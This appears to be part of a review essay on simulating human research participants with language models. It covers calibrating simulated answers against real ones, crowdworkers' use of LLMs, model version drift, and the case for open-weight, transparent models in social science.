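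Simulated participants have similar problems in opinion polling. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly and are especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In the *Nature* study, by contrast, any differences in accuracy favored white and Republican samples. The studies measured different things, and a model can misstate what a group thinks while correctly predicting how the group will respond to a message.

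### Adding simulated answers to real ones

In a skeptical post, *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) makes a useful distinction between forecasting and measurement. A forecaster can predict an election without talking to voters, and the vote count will show whether the forecast was good. A poll is supposed to measure what people think today, and there is no later count to check it against. GPT-4 did well at forecasting the results of experiments, where its forecasts could be checked, but that doesn't justify reporting simulated answers as a measurement.

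Hullman and colleagues similarly distinguish two ways of justifying a simulation. In one, heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers match in one setting, then rely on the simulation in a related setting where they have no human data. Better prompts or fine-tuning may improve the match, but a good match in one setting doesn't guarantee that the model has no systematic error in another. They therefore consider this approach useful for exploratory work, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of many designs to try on people, but unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis.

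Statistical calibration corrects a model's estimates using human answers collected in the same study. Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 rural retirees and gets an average of 4.1 for worry about the hospital. The researcher also surveys 400 real retirees, chosen at random from the same population, and has the model predict their answers. The model predicts an average of 4.0, but the retirees average 3.6. The model is therefore about 0.4 too high, and the corrected estimate is 4.1 − 0.4 = 3.7. In an experiment, the researcher can make the same correction in each condition before calculating the difference between conditions.

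A bad model does not bias this estimate, because the real answers correct its average error. A good model makes the estimate more precise. With a very large simulated sample and the best weighting of the predictions, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. If *ρ* is 0.3, near the top of what Zhang and Ma mostly found for single questions, the variance falls by 9 percent, and 1,000 real participants give as much precision as about 1,100 would without the model. If *ρ* were 0.85, they would give as much as about 3,600. But the well-known figure of 0.85 is a correlation between predicted and actual effects across experiments, and predicting one person's answer is much harder.

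Calibration is safe but may not save much money. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when several versions of the method improve precision, and they provide software for dividing a budget between human participants and model predictions. Hullman and colleagues see the most promise in studies that need very large samples, for example to detect small effects or compare many conditions. Schröder's team cites the objection that researchers who must collect human data to check a simulation might as well use only the human data. With calibration, researchers can use both, which is worthwhile if the predictions are good enough. Calibration can't help where there are no human answers at all, as with the simulated Mars crew.

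### When the human participants use language models

Both approaches assume that the human answers come from humans, but the *Science* article's forecast about crowdworking platforms puts this in doubt. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed participants on one such platform, and 34 percent reported using LLMs to help answer open-ended questions.

The forecast was right about the danger, though it need not come from bots, since a real person can pass every identity check and then paste in a model's answer. The 34 percent figure could be too low, because people may not admit to something that could lose them paid work. But it doesn't mean that a third of all answers are artificial, because some people may use a model only occasionally or to tidy their grammar. It also doesn't cover ratings and multiple-choice questions. The platforms are less reliable for research that depends on people's own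 words, but this evidence doesn't show that they are useless.

If people in the human comparison group used LLMs to answer, a simulation will match the group more closely without being any more like people, and calibrating to that group will move the estimate toward the wrong answer. Researchers could use human data from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but those studies are more likely to be in the models' training data. Researchers therefore still need new human data, and may have to collect some of it in person.

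## Closed models, repeatable research and the case for openness

A researcher who checks a model against new human answers learns how well it did that day. That is much less useful if the company that owns the model then changes it. In *Science*, Grossmann and his coauthors gave the difficulty of replicating such work as one reason for wanting open-source models instead of a proprietary "black box."

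Parker was more emphatic about openness than Grossmann when each spoke alone. In the University of Waterloo release, she said, "we must ensure that social science LLMs, like all scientific models, are open-source." She meant that anyone should be able to examine, test and modify the algorithms and, "ideally," the data. In *Beyond the hype*, his essay for The Conversation, Grossmann asks for access to information about training data, which he says is a mystery for all commercial models. He doesn't call for the models themselves to be open.

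The two requests would solve different problems. A company could publish a complete account of its training data and still withdraw the model a year later. It could also release the weights without disclosing the training data, and anyone could then rerun a study indefinitely.

### A survey in March and again in June

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test used 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of them in March but only 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times, but 27 percent of its answers changed. Chance explains only a small part of that change, since two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8 percent of the questions in March and 7 percent in June.

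A social scientist who started a project on GPT-4 that spring might have had to abandon it by summer. But the questions asked for the model's own opinion, and a prompt describing a person might have produced fewer refusals.

In the same study's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, cite this test as a change of "up to 60%," but the larger change Chen and colleagues report is 33 percentage points.

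The result also does not show that GPT-4 lost ability. The first draft of the study tested only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that all the versions were mostly guessing. GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Chen and colleagues later added their own composites, but many of those end in an even digit or a 5 and are easy to spot, which may be why the March version still scored 84 percent.

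For a social scientist, a change in how a model guesses can matter as much as a loss of ability. A simulated survey measures the model's tendency to give one answer over another, and an update can shift that tendency even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

Michaelov and colleagues call this the versioning problem. Companies don't always announce updates, and one product name can cover several versions. Companies also retire old models. Both versions of GPT-3.5 used in the prime-number study are gone, so nobody can repeat that part of it. The European Open Source AI Index gives Claude Opus 3 as a more recent example and notes that keeping old models available for research goes against their makers' business interests.

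Suppose one team simulates rural retirees with a closed model and reports that their worry about the hospital averages 4.1. A year later, a second team follows the same steps and gets 3.6. The first team may have made a mistake, or the company may have changed the model, and neither team can find out which. With an open-weight model, the second team could run the same weights. Small differences might remain, because hardware, software and numerical precision affect the output. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report these details, note when and where they downloaded the model, and keep a copy if they can.

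A fixed model can still be wrong, but it will be wrong in the same way every time, so other researchers can find and measure the error. This is much harder if the model keeps changing.

### The model inside the product

Even if a closed model never changed, researchers couldn't be sure what they were studying. A chatbot is a product with a language model inside it. The company may add hidden instructions before the user's question, filter the answer, or let the system search the web or store facts from earlier conversations. Researchers therefore can't tell which component is responsible for an answer, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

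If simulated retirees never object to foreign doctors, the cause could be the training text, fine-tuning, a hidden instruction to be polite or a filter that removes hostile replies. Each calls for a different correction, and only the first two affect the model itself. If researchers use a system with web search to predict an experiment's result, it might find the published result and report it, and they would mistake this for a prediction. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a company's programming interface instead of its chat page, but they still have to trust the company's account of what happens between the request and the reply.

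Closed products also withhold information that would make research more precise. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the probability of each answer on a five-point scale. A researcher who sees only text has to ask the question repeatedly and count the answers. After 400 tries, the estimate for an answer with a probability of 45 percent would still have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

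The researcher could instead ask the model to state its probabilities, but the stated numbers may not match the ones the model uses to choose its words. Some companies return probabilities for the words their models produce, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that gives the full distribution or lets users look up the probability of a word they choose.

That limits the questions researchers can ask. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test in which a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers want to know whether a model gives "leaves," an unusual but workable choice, a higher probability than "water," which is impossible. The model's top answer may be neither word, so its text alone won't show which of the two has the higher probability.

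### Which claims a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues sort research by the kind of conclusion a scientist wants to draw. Their verdicts are as follows.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate possible solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
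| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
| Explain behavior from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if the company also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behavior from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may take training data or code as well |

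At present, "only in principle" is close to "no". A company could let users choose an exact version of a model, promise to keep it available for a reasonable period and offer some assurance that it had kept the promise, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does all three.

Their framework concerns claims about models, while social scientists usually want to make claims about people. But a claim about people that rests on a silicon sample assumes that the model used answers as those people would. Testing that assumption means measuring the model, which requires a fixed version of it.

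Some of the uses that Grossmann and colleagues proposed don't have to meet this requirement. If a researcher uses a closed model only to shortlist hospital appeals, nobody needs to be able to reproduce the list, because the evidence comes from the human experiment. Statistical calibration is fairly safe too, since the model only has to stay the same until the study ends. If the researchers save every simulated answer, others can repeat the analysis even after the company retires the model.

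Michaelov and colleagues also accept the use of closed models in studies of the products themselves. Someone who studies how chatbots affect users should generally study the chatbots people use, and a single documented case of harm can matter even if it never recurs. A closed model can also serve as a rough upper benchmark for open ones, or help with a mathematical proof that others can check.

For everything else, they advise reviewers that unjustified use of a closed model is valid grounds for rejecting a paper. This may be too strict for simulated participants. Psychologists can't rerun an experiment on the same people in the same state of mind either, so they recruit new people and see whether the result holds. A team could repeat a simulation on models from several companies, and a result that appeared in all of them would not depend on any one version. GPT-4's success at predicting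 experiments is more convincing because prominent open-weight models also did well. But when the models disagree, researchers need to know why, and they usually can't find out with closed models.

### Degrees of openness

Grossmann and colleagues named BLOOM, Cerebras-GPT and LLaMA as examples of transparent methods, but they were not equally open. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM's weights and training code in 2022 under a license that forbids certain harmful uses, and gave researchers access to part of the training data. The chip company Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT under a permissive software license and trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text. The original LLaMA would not have met Parker's standard. Meta gave its weights only to researchers who applied, for noncommercial use, and described its data sources but published neither the assembled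 dataset nor the training code.

Most models that people now call open resemble LLaMA in this respect. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) lists 23 organizations and their model families, and all but two offer open weights. Those weights let a researcher rerun a study, but they don't show what text the developer trained the model on. A researcher needs to search that text to find out whether a model predicted an experiment's results or was trained on the published results.

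Fully open models make the search possible. Michaelov and colleagues name three families of them: OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI; Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI; and SmolLM, from the company Hugging Face. All three come with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A researcher could give each checkpoint the same questionnaire to see when a prejudice appears, then look at the text the developers had used up to that point. If the developers have also trained the same model several times from different random starting points, the researcher can see whether the prejudice appears every time or only by chance.

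The term "open-source" obscures these differences. In 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. This is less than Parker would ideally want, yet few developers provide it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required detail about the training data.

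*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and its partners, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41 points out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before. The fall may be partly due to changes in the indicators, several of which became harder to satisfy. The five companies that release open weights outscored the eight that don't, but some of the best-known open developers did badly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Alibaba makes Qwen, the family that Binz, Grief-Albert and their colleagues used to compare base and fine-tuned models, so even those careful comparisons used models whose training data outsiders know little about.

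IBM scored 95 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which suggests that a large company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Stanford CRFM found such companies considerably more transparent than those that sell to consumers. The paper reports that companies are most secretive about their training data and the computing power they use for training, so Grossmann's complaint from 2023 still largely holds.

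Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data. This should help researchers judge whether a model relied too heavily on English-language websites, as Grossmann feared, but it is unlikely to show whether the data included a particular questionnaire. To check that, researchers would need the data itself.

### What researchers now ask of one another

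In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) also urge their own field, psychology, to prioritize open models and standardize how it reports their use. M. J. Crockett, a Princeton psychologist and coauthor of the comment, goes further in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026), objecting that companies adjust their models to satisfy corporate goals and that their executives do not want the same things as scientists. According to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*, Arthur Spirling, a political scientist at New York University, had raised similar concerns, pointing out that companies can change their training data or business models at any time.

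A much larger group has agreed on what studies should report. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Their coauthors include Crockett and McLoughlin, along with Lisa Argyle, Ashwini Ashokkumar and Robb Willer, whose studies used simulated participants. Researchers who follow the checklist, called *GUIDE-LLM*, report the exact version of the model, the date of access, the prompts and settings such as temperature. They also report whether the system could remember earlier conversations and whether people checked its output.

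These items would have helped with much of the confusion over simulated samples, including the effect of the settings that Cummins varied. But reporting whether the model's weights are open or closed is optional. A researcher could complete every required item for a closed model, and readers could still be unable to repeat the study a year later. Michaelov and colleagues propose a stricter checklist, in which authors must say whether the system is stable and available for others to test, and give a strong justification if it is not. The milder checklist may do more good in the short run, because researchers who depend on closed models can adopt it without changing their methods.

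### Performance, cost and misuse

An obvious reason to use a closed model is that it may perform better. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model on a broad performance index, and cited an estimate that open models trail by about four months on average. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but the index and the estimate come from the outside groups Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. Closed models kept a clearer lead in professional knowledge work and handling very long documents.

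A delay of four months shouldn't trouble most social scientists, whose studies often take longer. General performance is also a poor guide to how well a model imitates people, since fine-tuning that makes a model more useful can make its answers less human. Open weights can even help social scientists gain accuracy. Centaur, for example, exists only because researchers could download Llama and train it further.

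Stoltz and colleagues give another reason not to choose a model by its published scores. They describe an attempt to check seven papers that claimed extra training had improved models' reasoning. The apparent gains arose largely because the scores for the original models were too low. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and to test the whole procedure on the actual research task.

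Cost is a more serious obstacle. Mozilla reports a survey in which 27 percent of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, more than named any other problem. The best model that would run on a single server scored ten points below the top of the performance index, and the best for a single graphics processor 23 points below. These gaps would matter to a psychology department without its own computing cluster.

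Researchers don't have to own the hardware to use open-weight models. Several companies run these models for a small fee, and Michaelov and colleagues point to publicly supported services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to models' internal states. These services also reduce the inequality of access that Grossmann and colleagues worried about. A hosting company could still change the numerical precision or close down, but another company could run the same weights.

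The hardest objection to answer is that open models can be misused. Once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. But science benefits from this permanence, because anyone can repeat a study on the same model. The risk of misuse grows with the model's abilities. A small model that simulates opinions about a hospital is of little use to a criminal, while a leading model might help one a great deal.

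Developers could try to keep the benefit and limit the risk by giving weights only to approved researchers. Meta did this with the original LLaMA, but someone leaked the weights online within about two weeks. For the most powerful models, a company could instead keep the weights and guarantee long-term access to fixed versions, including base versions, without hidden instructions or filters. Researchers could then repeat one another's studies, though they would have to trust the company and could not examine the model's internal workings. Parker's demand for open-source models is easier to defend for the small and medium-sized models that most social science needs. Governments could ban even those, but according to Mozilla, the US government had debated banning open weights and decided against it by September 2026.
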